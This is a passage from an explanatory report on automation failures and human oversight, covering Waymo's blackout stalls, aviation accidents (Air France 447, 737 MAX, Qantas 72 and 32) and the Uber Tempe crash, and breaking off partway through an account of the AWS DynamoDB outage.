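On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The company says that the outage caused a spike in these requests, and that the backlog left some cars waiting and added to the congestion.

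The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, testified that the cars coped with the early stages of the blackout but struggled as it continued into the evening. Waymo eventually suspended its service and told the cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

At a California Public Utilities Commission conference in January 2026, Waymo said stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company withheld the number of stalled cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing in March cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more.

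Emergency services also had trouble reaching Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo explained that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The event that stalled the cars therefore also overloaded the backup for dealing with them. City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relied too much on first responders to move its vehicles.

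Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. The software did, however, determine how often cars requested help. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks when its fleet was smaller and had not yet adapted them to its current size.

### Why average demand is the wrong guide

A hypothetical example shows how a well-staffed operations centre can fail. Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each of which needs help every 100 minutes on average, and an agent takes about a minute to handle each request. Ten agents would match the average demand of ten requests a minute, but queues would build up because requests arrive irregularly, so the company employs 15. If the cars run into trouble independently, a standard queueing formula called Erlang C predicts that about 90 per cent of requests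 will reach an agent at once and that the average wait will be just over a second.

A power cut then makes each moving car request help every 25 minutes. Requests jump to 40 a minute, but the agents can still answer only 15. Stopped cars send no new requests, so if Q cars are stopped, their number grows at the rate

dQ/dt = (1,000 − Q)/25 − 15.

Growth ends when Q reaches 625, because the 375 cars still moving then send exactly 15 requests a minute.

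| Time since the power cut | Cars stopped | Wait for a car that stops now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 210 | 14 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 440 | 29 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 570 | 38 minutes |
| Eventually | 625 | 42 minutes |

If requests were independent and averaged ten a minute, fewer than one minute in a trillion would bring 40 or more. A shared cause, such as a power cut, makes such a surge quite likely sooner or later but barely affects the average. One three-hour power cut a year would add at most 5,400 requests to an annual total of about 5.3 million, or 0.1 per cent.

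The company could employ more than 40 agents, but most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also apply one answer to many cars, since their requests all concern the same power cut. Stanford CIS points out that when cars block one another, as they did in San Francisco, an agent may have to move one before another can leave, which is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case.

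Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, 15 agents could keep up only if requests rose by less than half, so this change could help a great deal. It also removes some human checks when the roads are unusual. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often agents had been telling them not to go. The change deals with a surge that Waymo has now seen, but a flood or an earthquake might produce a different one. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor quoted by Insurance Journal, thinks regulators need to set rules for how companies use remote operation.

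Adding more remote agents does not help when a car sends no request. If the software treats a motorway lane closed for roadworks as open, for example, nothing prompts the car to request help, and an agent could step in only if they were already watching it.

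## Accident investigations where the human safeguard failed

Records of everyday use cover much ordinary work but few serious failures. Accident investigators start with a failure and work backwards, using flight recorders, video, maintenance files and interviews. In three much-studied cases, a company relied on a person to prevent an accident. The pilots of Air France 447 had to take over when the autopilot disconnected. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had to stop an automatic function that was pushing the nose down. In Tempe, Arizona, a test driver had to watch the road while the car drove itself.

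*Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes five questions that Barnhart and colleagues proposed in 1975 for finding where such a sequence went wrong. The questions are whether the pilot had the right information, evaluated it properly, formed a true picture of the aircraft's state, chose the safest option and carried it out. They roughly match the time budget's four steps of noticing, understanding, deciding and acting.

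### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Nearly four hours later it was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in charge. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed.

Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, 3,900 metres down. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation authority, uses the recorders to reconstruct the last minutes:

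| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up. The stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 0:31 | The left airspeed display recovers. The aircraft has lost about 50 knots in the climb. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling up. |
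| About 1:00 | All three airspeed readings agree again, at 185 knots. |
| About 1:40 | The captain returns. The airspeeds become invalid and the stall warning stops. |
| About 2:10 | The copilot pushes the nose down. The airspeeds return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. The A330's flight computers normally limit this angle, so the aircraft cannot stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. The computers need reliable airspeeds to do this, so they compare three readings and reject any that strays too far from the other two. If the remaining two also disagree, or if the speed in use drops by more than 30 knots in a second, the computers switch to "alternate law". In this mode the stick still raises and lowers the nose much as before,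 but the computers no longer prevent a stall, and the pilots get only a warning.

The crew therefore lost the protection at the same time as the autopilot and the speed readings. They also had little margin, because at cruising altitude the stall warning speed is only about 40 knots below the normal speed, and the climb soon used that up.

The stall warning depended on airspeed. The sensors on the fuselage that measure the angle of attack need enough airflow to work properly, so the designers made the system ignore them, and silence the warning, when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false alarms, and an A330 in normal flight never goes that slowly. But this aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up and an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured speeds dropped below the limit. The warning stopped after 54 seconds, although the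 stall had become much worse. It came back when the copilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct response.

This breaks Vicente and Rasmussen's rule that a cue should always correspond to the same condition, because silence from the stall warning could mean that the aircraft was flying normally or that it was deep in a stall. A pilot who judged each action by whether the warning stopped would have learned to pull up.

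The crew could still have worked out what was happening. A blocked Pitot probe greatly affects indicated speed but barely affects indicated altitude. In an example from the BEA, icing that reduces the indicated speed from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.3 lowers the indicated altitude from 35,000 feet to about 34,700. A loss of many thousands of feet therefore had to be real. The nose was up, and the engines were close to full power when the captain returned. An aircraft that falls that fast with its nose up and its engines near full power has almost certainly stalled. An angle-of-attack display would have made the stall much easier to recognise, but the cockpit did not have one.

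The pilots also had reasons to suspect that the aircraft was flying too fast rather than stalling. BEA notes that pilots learn to regard flying too fast as a serious danger, although modern wings and flight controls have reduced it. A pilot who believes the aircraft is going too fast may raise the nose, which makes a stall worse. The crossbars that guide the pilot's steering on the main displays disappeared, and could return by themselves once the speeds were valid. BEA concluded that the crossbars could have led the crew to think their actions were appropriate. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the pilots never mentioned the stall warning.

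The crew noticed the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, so their main failure was in understanding the problem. They did not connect the loss with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and later did not recognise the stall. By then the copilot had also made a control error, raising the nose from about 2.5 degrees in the cruise to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The left display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and holding a suitable nose angle and thrust would have kept the aircraft safe while the probes cleared.

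This failure had been foreseen. Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but BEA found that they had not trained for it at high altitude, where an aircraft responds differently. Over the same period, the copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours but made only 16 landings, so he probably spent most of that time watching an autopilot. These figures fit Bainbridge's argument about lost practice and Norman's about poor feedback.

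A better probe might have prevented the problem. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France knew of weaknesses in the probes and had begun replacing them two days before the accident. The European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the replacement.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Just over four months later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. In both accidents MCAS, the flight-control function described earlier, pushed the nose down because a sensor wrongly indicated a very high angle of attack.

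The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one of them at a time. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the Lion Air crash to a faulty sensor that mechanics had recently installed. It read about 20 degrees too high. The flight went roughly as follows:

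| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:20 | The aircraft takes off. The captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall, and continues for most of the flight. |
| 6:22 | The crew retracts the flaps, which allows MCAS to operate. It pushes the nose down until the crew extends the flaps again. |
| 6:25 | The crew retracts the flaps a second time. MCAS resumes, and the captain repeatedly corrects it. |
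| About 6:31 | The captain hands over to the first officer, who makes smaller corrections. The nose drops further. |
| About 6:32 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. Pilots could interrupt MCAS and move the stabiliser back with switches on the control column. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. The captain moved the stabiliser back more than 20 times, but this did not remove the cause.

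Pilots of the 737 MAX could stop the automatic stabiliser movements with two cut-out switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's motor and left them to turn a wheel by hand. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic commands, so pilots could still run the motor from the switches on the control column. On the MAX, either cut-out switch disabled both the automatic commands and the column switches. Pilots therefore could not stop the one function they disagreed with and keep the motor, which is the problem of directability that Christoffersen and Woods described.

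Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS command within four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. A full MCAS command originally lasted just over nine seconds, so a pilot who responded in four seconds would stop it a little before halfway, but by ten seconds it would already have finished.

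Boeing also expected pilots to recognise MCAS moving the stabiliser as a runaway stabiliser, a known emergency with a memorised procedure. But its simulator tests had left out the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The Lion Air crew had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings before MCAS started. A runaway stabiliser normally moves continuously, but this one stopped whenever a pilot corrected it. Boeing had also assumed that the correction would take no exceptional strength, yet near the end of the flight the first officer was pulling on the column with a force of 103 pounds.

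Pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that Indonesian investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if MCAS malfunctioned. An alert meant to show when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft, because Boeing's software had mistakenly linked it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought.

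The same aircraft had suffered similar trouble the previous evening. That crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta. KNKT found that the crew's defect entry was incomplete and that mechanics did not fix the fault. The next crew had neither a description of MCAS nor a full account of what had worked the night before.

The crew of Lion Air 610 noticed the nose going down and corrected it, but did not understand why this kept happening. This was mainly a failure of understanding, and it relates to the design principle of visible state. The display needed to show that MCAS was active and that its data were suspect, which are two of the items on Mumaw's list.

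After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure. The Ethiopian crew got further than the Lion Air crew and operated the cut-out switches about two minutes after take-off, but by then MCAS had already moved the stabiliser well out of position. They had left the engines at take-off thrust, and as the aircraft sped up, the force of the air made the trim wheel too hard to turn by hand. They apparently switched the stabiliser motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

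Here the crew identified the right procedure but could not complete it. Reducing thrust earlier might have made the wheel easier to turn, but the cut-out was a poor safeguard for a busy crew because the task became physically harder the longer they took. In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, said the Indonesian findings confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that the FAA's oversight was inadequate.

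Boeing redesigned MCAS before the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. It now:

- compares both sensors and switches off if they differ by too much;
- acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high;
- cannot push the nose down further than pilots can correct by pulling on the control column.

The FAA also required a working disagreement alert and simulator training for pilots.

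Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that newly certificated 737s must have better protection against false angle-of-attack readings from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft must have it by October 2029. Pilots must also be able to silence stall and overspeed warnings. This matters because the Lion Air crew had to diagnose the fault while a false stall warning shook the captain's control column.

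### The 2026 inquiry into aborted landings

In September 2026, the FAA began investigating another automation fault in some 737 MAX aircraft. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported that a flight guidance system could disengage during a go-around, when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away. According to Johnsson's *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* (2026), this can happen if a pilot changes the programmed route after a missed approach. The autopilot may then drop vertical navigation, which follows the planned heights, and switch to a simpler way of controlling the nose.

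An FAA review board decided on 2 October that the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots retain full control and the cockpit indications are "clear and unambiguous". The agency said it would consider further action if it received new information. Boeing has given airlines interim procedures and is working on a permanent software fix, according to *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026). The FAA certified the MAX 10, which uses the affected software, on 20 October.

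The fault is less dangerous than the original MCAS because it removes an aid instead of working against the pilots. But the FAA's reasoning depends on the crew noticing a change of mode at a busy moment, and Ryan notes that the fault adds to their workload. Gawron lists the 2013 crash of a Boeing 777 in San Francisco, which happened after a pilot unintentionally deactivated automatic speed control and the crew failed to monitor the airspeed. A crew busy with the climb, the route and the radio can miss an indication that would be clear to someone looking for it. A simulator test with crews who did not expect the fault would show how quickly they notice it.

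Crews also need to know that the fault exists. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that the fault first appeared at the Canadian airline WestJet in November 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* says Boeing did not inform other customers for nearly two years. Many US crews had avoided the problem because their airlines were so worried about faults in the newer software that they had kept a version almost ten years old.

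### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes the data the car recorded:

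| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Changed the label to "other" and treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Changed back to "other", partly in the car's lane |
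| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and held back emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |
| 0.02 | Recorded the operator starting to steer |

The system used the labels to predict movement. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane and that an "other" object would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier movements to predict its path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly predicted her path without the earlier movements that showed she was crossing. The NTSB also found, as Fortune (2019) reports, that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

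Uber had limited emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the system detected an emergency, it waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take control, but it did not alert the operator during that second. After the wait, the car would brake if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even though harder braking might have made the crash less severe.

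A short calculation shows how little time was left. The car was travelling at 45 mph, or about 20 metres a second. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it needed

20.1² / (2 × 7) = 29 metres

to stop, which is the distance it covered in 1.4 seconds. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, and the operator looked up at about 1 second. Both were too late to stop in time at that rate. But if the brakes had reached that force immediately when the system recognised the emergency, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 18 mph instead of 39.

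The operator had been looking down towards a mobile phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This operator did not notice the hazard early enough to take the other steps. The NTSB called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The operator's job was to watch, whereas Parasuraman and colleagues' volunteers had other tasks competing for their attention.

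Uber had made the operator's job harder by cutting the crew of each test car from two people to one a few months before the crash. The remaining person had to monitor both the road and the system, with no colleague to notice a lapse in attention. Cameras filmed the operators, but Uber rarely checked the recordings for rule violations. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency, and attributed this to an inadequate safety culture.

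Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with automatic braking on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber made these Volvo systems available again after the crash. It also revised its own software and told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

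The design principle most relevant to Tempe is Billings's rule that automation should never fail silently. The system reclassified the object several times before it detected an emergency, a sign that it was not interpreting the scene reliably. It could have slowed down or alerted the operator then. Keeping the operator involved would also have helped, but watching for hours is hard even for a conscientious person. The simulations suggest that an independent automatic brake would have been a better safeguard against this failure.

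### What accident reports add and leave out

Accident investigators can reconstruct interactions that few experimenters would think to test. Without the Air France flight recorder, which held 1,300 kinds of data, investigators might never have learned that the stall warning returned when the copilot pushed the nose down. They can also find causes that an experiment with one person and one display would miss, such as a decision, made long before the accident, to keep a weak probe in service or remove a second operator.

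Recordings can reveal what people misremember or are unwilling to admit. In the NTSB's preliminary account of the Tempe crash, the operator said she had been watching the system's display and had not been using either of her phones. Video and phone records later contradicted this. Voluntary reports can also understate a problem. In a 1996 FAA review that Gawron describes, only 6 per cent of reports involved pilots being unaware of the automation's mode. The reviewers thought this figure might be too low, because pilots cannot easily report something they never noticed.

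Hindsight bias is hard to correct. Anyone reading about Air France 447 already knows that the aircraft stalled, so the stall warning stands out from the other messages and alarms. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had ended judged that ending more likely, even when asked to ignore what they knew. BEA's summary of the accident accurately lists several things the crew failed to identify, but the list doesn't explain why the pilots' actions made sense to them. BEA recognised this problem and set up a group of pilots and human factors specialists to study the crew's behaviour.

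Investigators also choose cases by their outcome. The BEA examined 13 earlier cases in which A330 or A340 crews lost reliable airspeed in the cruise and kept control. Adding Air France 447 gives one crash in 14 cases. These cases are not a random sample, since many crews who handled the problem easily may never have filed a detailed report. Even if they were, the true share of such events ending in a crash could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 34 per cent.

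The other two cases have the same gap. Three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation in airline service, and one landed safely. At the time of the crash, Uber was struggling to average 13 miles between interventions in Arizona, so its operators were taking over at least 77 times per 1,000 miles. Many of those interventions were probably unnecessary or minor, but some may have prevented a collision. The one fatal failure is not enough to calculate how reliable the operators were.

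It is also hard to tell which features of an accident were unusual without comparing it with uneventful cases. Video showed that the Tempe operator was distracted, but researchers would need similar video from trips that ended safely to know how much distraction raised the risk. Similarly, the Air France copilot had made few landings, but many long-haul pilots land just as rarely and never lose control.

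Investigators rarely measure how much each cause contributed to an accident. Indonesian investigators list contributing factors without ranking them, so readers can give them different weights. The Independent wrote that the Lion Air report primarily blamed Boeing, while AP described a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and poor maintenance. Official investigators also disagree. Ethiopian investigators attributed the false sensor readings on flight 302 to an electrical fault, but US investigators thought a bird had probably struck the sensor. The Americans also objected that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to the crew's performance in their report.

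Experiments can fill some of these gaps. In Casner and colleagues' simulator test, nearly all the pilots recognised false airspeed readings, and nearly all set off the stall warning. Experienced pilots evidently often have the kind of trouble that began on Air France 447, which the accident report alone could not establish. The test used a different aircraft and different faults, so it cannot show how many of those pilots would have recovered over the Atlantic.

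## Unforeseen failures that people recovered from

Accident investigators mostly study failures that people did not catch. When somebody catches one, there may be no damage or injury, and so no inquiry. A pilot notes the fault in the aircraft's log, a mechanic changes a part, and few other people hear about it. The pilot may not think of it as a rescue, because dealing with faults is part of the job.

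Investigating only accidents can badly distort the record, because it leaves out the failures that crews recovered from. Suppose a fault that would destroy an aircraft if nobody acted occurs on 1,000 flights, and crews recover from it 990 times. Investigators see ten crashes and may well find a crew error in each. Someone who read only their reports would then conclude that crews caused every accident, although crews prevented 99 per cent of the crashes the fault would have caused.

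### Studying what goes right

Researchers in resilience engineering, which became its own field in the 2000s, study ordinary work as well as accidents. One of its founders, the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, distinguishes Safety-I, in which a system is safe if few things go wrong, from Safety-II, in which it is safe if as many things as possible go right. He argues that good and bad outcomes mostly come from the same behaviour. People constantly adjust to missing parts, late information and procedures that don't quite fit, and these adjustments nearly always work. An investigator who finds that such an adjustment preceded an accident may call it the cause, without knowing that people make the same adjustment every day and no accident follows.

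Hollnagel looks for four abilities: responding to trouble, monitoring for it, anticipating it and learning from it. David Woods, another founder, is more interested in what happens when a system reaches its limits. A brittle system works well in the conditions its designers expected and fails suddenly outside them. Other systems can adapt, usually because people have spare time, staff or equipment to use on a new problem. A company that cuts these reserves may notice no effect until something unexpected happens.

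Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticises the approach in *Safety III* (2020), arguing that Hollnagel caricatures traditional safety engineering. Hindsight bias is also a problem, because a safe landing can make everything the crew did look wise. Before crediting people with a recovery, it helps to ask what would have happened if they had done nothing.

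### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains how the spikes reached the controls. The flight computers compared three values for the angle of attack and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but a second one 1.2 seconds later could get through.

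Two minutes after the spikes began, the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the dive threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A milder dive followed nearly three minutes after the first.

The pilots had to work out which information to believe. Code7700, a website for pilots that quotes the full Australian report, describes brief stall and overspeed warnings that recurred for the rest of the flight. The captain's speed and altitude readings also fluctuated. But the other two air data units were working normally, so the crew had reliable readings to compare with the bad ones. According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, the captain pulled back on the stick when the aircraft dived, which had no effect at first but then worked. He chose to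 fly by hand.

The crew had no procedure for this failure. Airbus issued one eight days later, telling pilots to switch off both parts of the faulty unit, according to a separate ATSB notice. During the flight, the crew judged that the aircraft might dive again and that some of the injured needed help quickly. They diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

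The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate, but thought the design flaw was very unlikely to have led to anything worse. The computers' command ended by itself, so the crew probably did not save the aircraft from the first dive. They deserve more credit for keeping control afterwards, which the crew of Air France 447 failed to do. A pilot who trusted the false warnings could have created a new danger.

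The same flight shows that a failure can go unnoticed when it causes no harm. Investigators found that the same unit on the same aircraft had failed in the same way two years earlier, in September 2006, without upsetting the flight. This could have served as a warning, but Airbus issued its procedure only after people had been hurt. Another unit failed in December 2008, when the procedure was in place, and again there was no dive. This doesn't prove the procedure worked, because the 2006 flight had been uneventful without it.

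### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. Fragments tore through the left wing and a fuel tank and cut bundles of wires. One fragment cut backup wires for systems that other fragments had already damaged. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the damage exceeded what regulators' guidance on engine bursts had predicted.

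The pilots heard two bangs. A monitoring system, which displays each fault with the steps for dealing with it, showed an overheating turbine and then many other problems. Nobody had written a procedure for so many faults at once. Some of the standard steps also gave unclear results. For example, the crew discharged both of the engine's fire extinguishers but never received confirmation that either had worked.

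The captain had immediately set the autopilot to hold the aircraft's altitude and heading. He expected the engines to reduce power automatically as the aircraft levelled off, noticed that they hadn't, and pulled the thrust levers back himself. The crew then considered returning at once, climbing or circling. Because the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, they decided to circle while they worked through the messages, and kept reviewing that decision. They asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes but needed about 50 to finish the initial procedures, whereas the Air France 447 crew had less than five minutes.

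An A380 normally flies with two pilots at the controls, but this flight had five in the cockpit, including a captain training to assess other pilots and that captain's supervisor. The captain in command flew the plane, the first officer worked through the messages, and the others helped.

Some of the crew's best decisions went beyond the displayed steps. Several messages called for moving fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance, but the crew did not know whether the fuel system was intact, so they chose not to. When they entered the damage into a program that calculates landing distance, it gave no answer. They knew the runway was dry, so they removed the allowances for a wet one, and the program then showed they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. They also tested how the aircraft handled before the approach.

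The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later wrote that he had stopped trying to track every failure and asked what still worked. This is knowledge-based reasoning in Rasmussen's sense. It starts from the purpose, landing safely, and works down to the lift, thrust, steering and brakes needed for it. A list of faults gives little help with this reasoning, and ecological displays are one attempt to support it better.

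The danger continued after landing because fuel was leaking from the left wing and the outer left engine would not shut down. Passengers left by stairs on the right-hand side, and the last of them got off about two hours after landing. An hour later, firefighters stopped the engine by pumping foam into it.

There is a strong case for crediting the crew, because no automatic system on board could have chosen a plan and landed the damaged aircraft. The crew also had standard procedures to work from, and the ATSB found that they had followed them as a competent team. Those procedures dealt with many of the separate faults, which left the pilots more time to think about how the faults combined.

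### The JetBlue pitch-down

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark in smooth air at 35,000 feet when it pitched down without a command from its pilots. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of US investigators' records, lists an altitude loss of about 100 feet and 22 minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa.

BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the autopilot, rather than the pilots, corrected the aircraft's movement after four or five seconds. The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025), also records that the autopilot stayed on.

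People on the ground did more to prevent a repeat. Within a month, engineers had traced the likely problem to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. Regulators in Europe and the United States ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. The approved replacement used an earlier version of the software.

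Airbus said that about 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of the 2,007 aircraft of these types on the US register might need it. The FAA acted quickly because, in the worst case, the fault could move the elevators enough to overstress the airframe, and a pilot might have no time to prevent the damage and no way to repair it.

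The cause remains uncertain despite the quick response. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive*, issued in July 2026, still describes the computer malfunction as a "possible contributing factor".

### Who restored control of the Air India A320?

On 4 August 2026, an Air India A320 with 145 people on board was cruising at 36,000 feet from Phuket to Delhi. It suddenly gained 372 feet, then dropped to 292 feet below its assigned height. Twenty-four people needed medical attention, and four had serious injuries. AAIB's *Preliminary Report*, by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, gives this sequence:

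| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 04:02:43 | The flight control system detects the loss of one of three hydraulic systems |
| 04:02:47 | It detects the loss of the other two |
| 04:02:48 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 04:02:51 | A stall warning sounds for two seconds |
| About 04:02:52 | One hydraulic system recovers, and the others follow within seconds |

The first officer tried to control the aircraft, the captain took over, and the flight returned to normal. Reuters' *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows* (2026) reports that the first officer's full nose-down input got "no direct response" until the hydraulics recovered. AAIB likewise attributes the control surfaces' recovery to the return of the hydraulics. Neither account describes anything the pilots did to restore the hydraulics.

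On this evidence, the aircraft's own systems restored the ability to control it. The autopilot was off, so the pilots still had to fly. They may have limited the drop, or made it worse if the nose-down command was still in place when the elevators started working again. Investigators would need to compare the pilots' stick movements with the aircraft's path to find out.

Nobody has established whether the pressure was actually lost or, if it was, why. Telangana Today (2026) reports that, according to Airbus's analysis, the controls stopped responding because at least two pressure switches showed low pressure. Airbus asked Air India to test the hydraulics and the sensors, so a false signal remains possible. A backup that lets two of the hydraulic systems support each other had been out of service for a week, but investigators have not said whether this mattered. The captain failed a drug test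 after the flight, but Reuters reported in August that nobody had found a link between the result and the altitude loss.

### The Amazon outage

Engineers who run large computer services also face failures that nobody planned for, though they may have hours to respond instead of seconds. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its northern Virginia region lost DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automation that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses.

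One program, the Planner, regularly produces new plans, which list the addresses that each entry should contain. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. That night, the copies got in each other's way:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then met unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of them.
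3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its out-of-date check, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The other Enactor ran a routine clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now in use.

This removed every address from DynamoDB's main entry. Deleting the active plan also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, which would normally have corrected the entry. The same problem blocked all three Enactors, so having extra copies did not help. As on Qantas 72, a safeguard that usually worked failed because of an unlucky sequence of timings.

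Engineers had to intervene by hand:

| Hours and minutes after the failure | What engineers did |
|---|---|
| 0:50 | Identified DynamoDB's DNS entries as the source |
| 1:27 | Got some internal services working and repaired tools they needed for the rest of the recovery |
| 2:37 | Restored all the DNS information |
| 4:26 | Limited incoming work and began restarting the system that manages physical servers |
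| 9:48 | Switched off an automatic safeguard that was removing working equipment |
| 11:35 | Began lifting the limits on incoming work |
| 14:02 | Returned the launch of new virtual machines to normal |

The original fault took a little over two and a half hours to fix, but recovery took about 12 hours more. While DynamoDB was down, the system that manages AWS's physical servers could not complete its regular checks on them, and it gradually lost its "leases", the records of which servers it managed. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many leases at once that the attempts timed out before they finished and had to start again.

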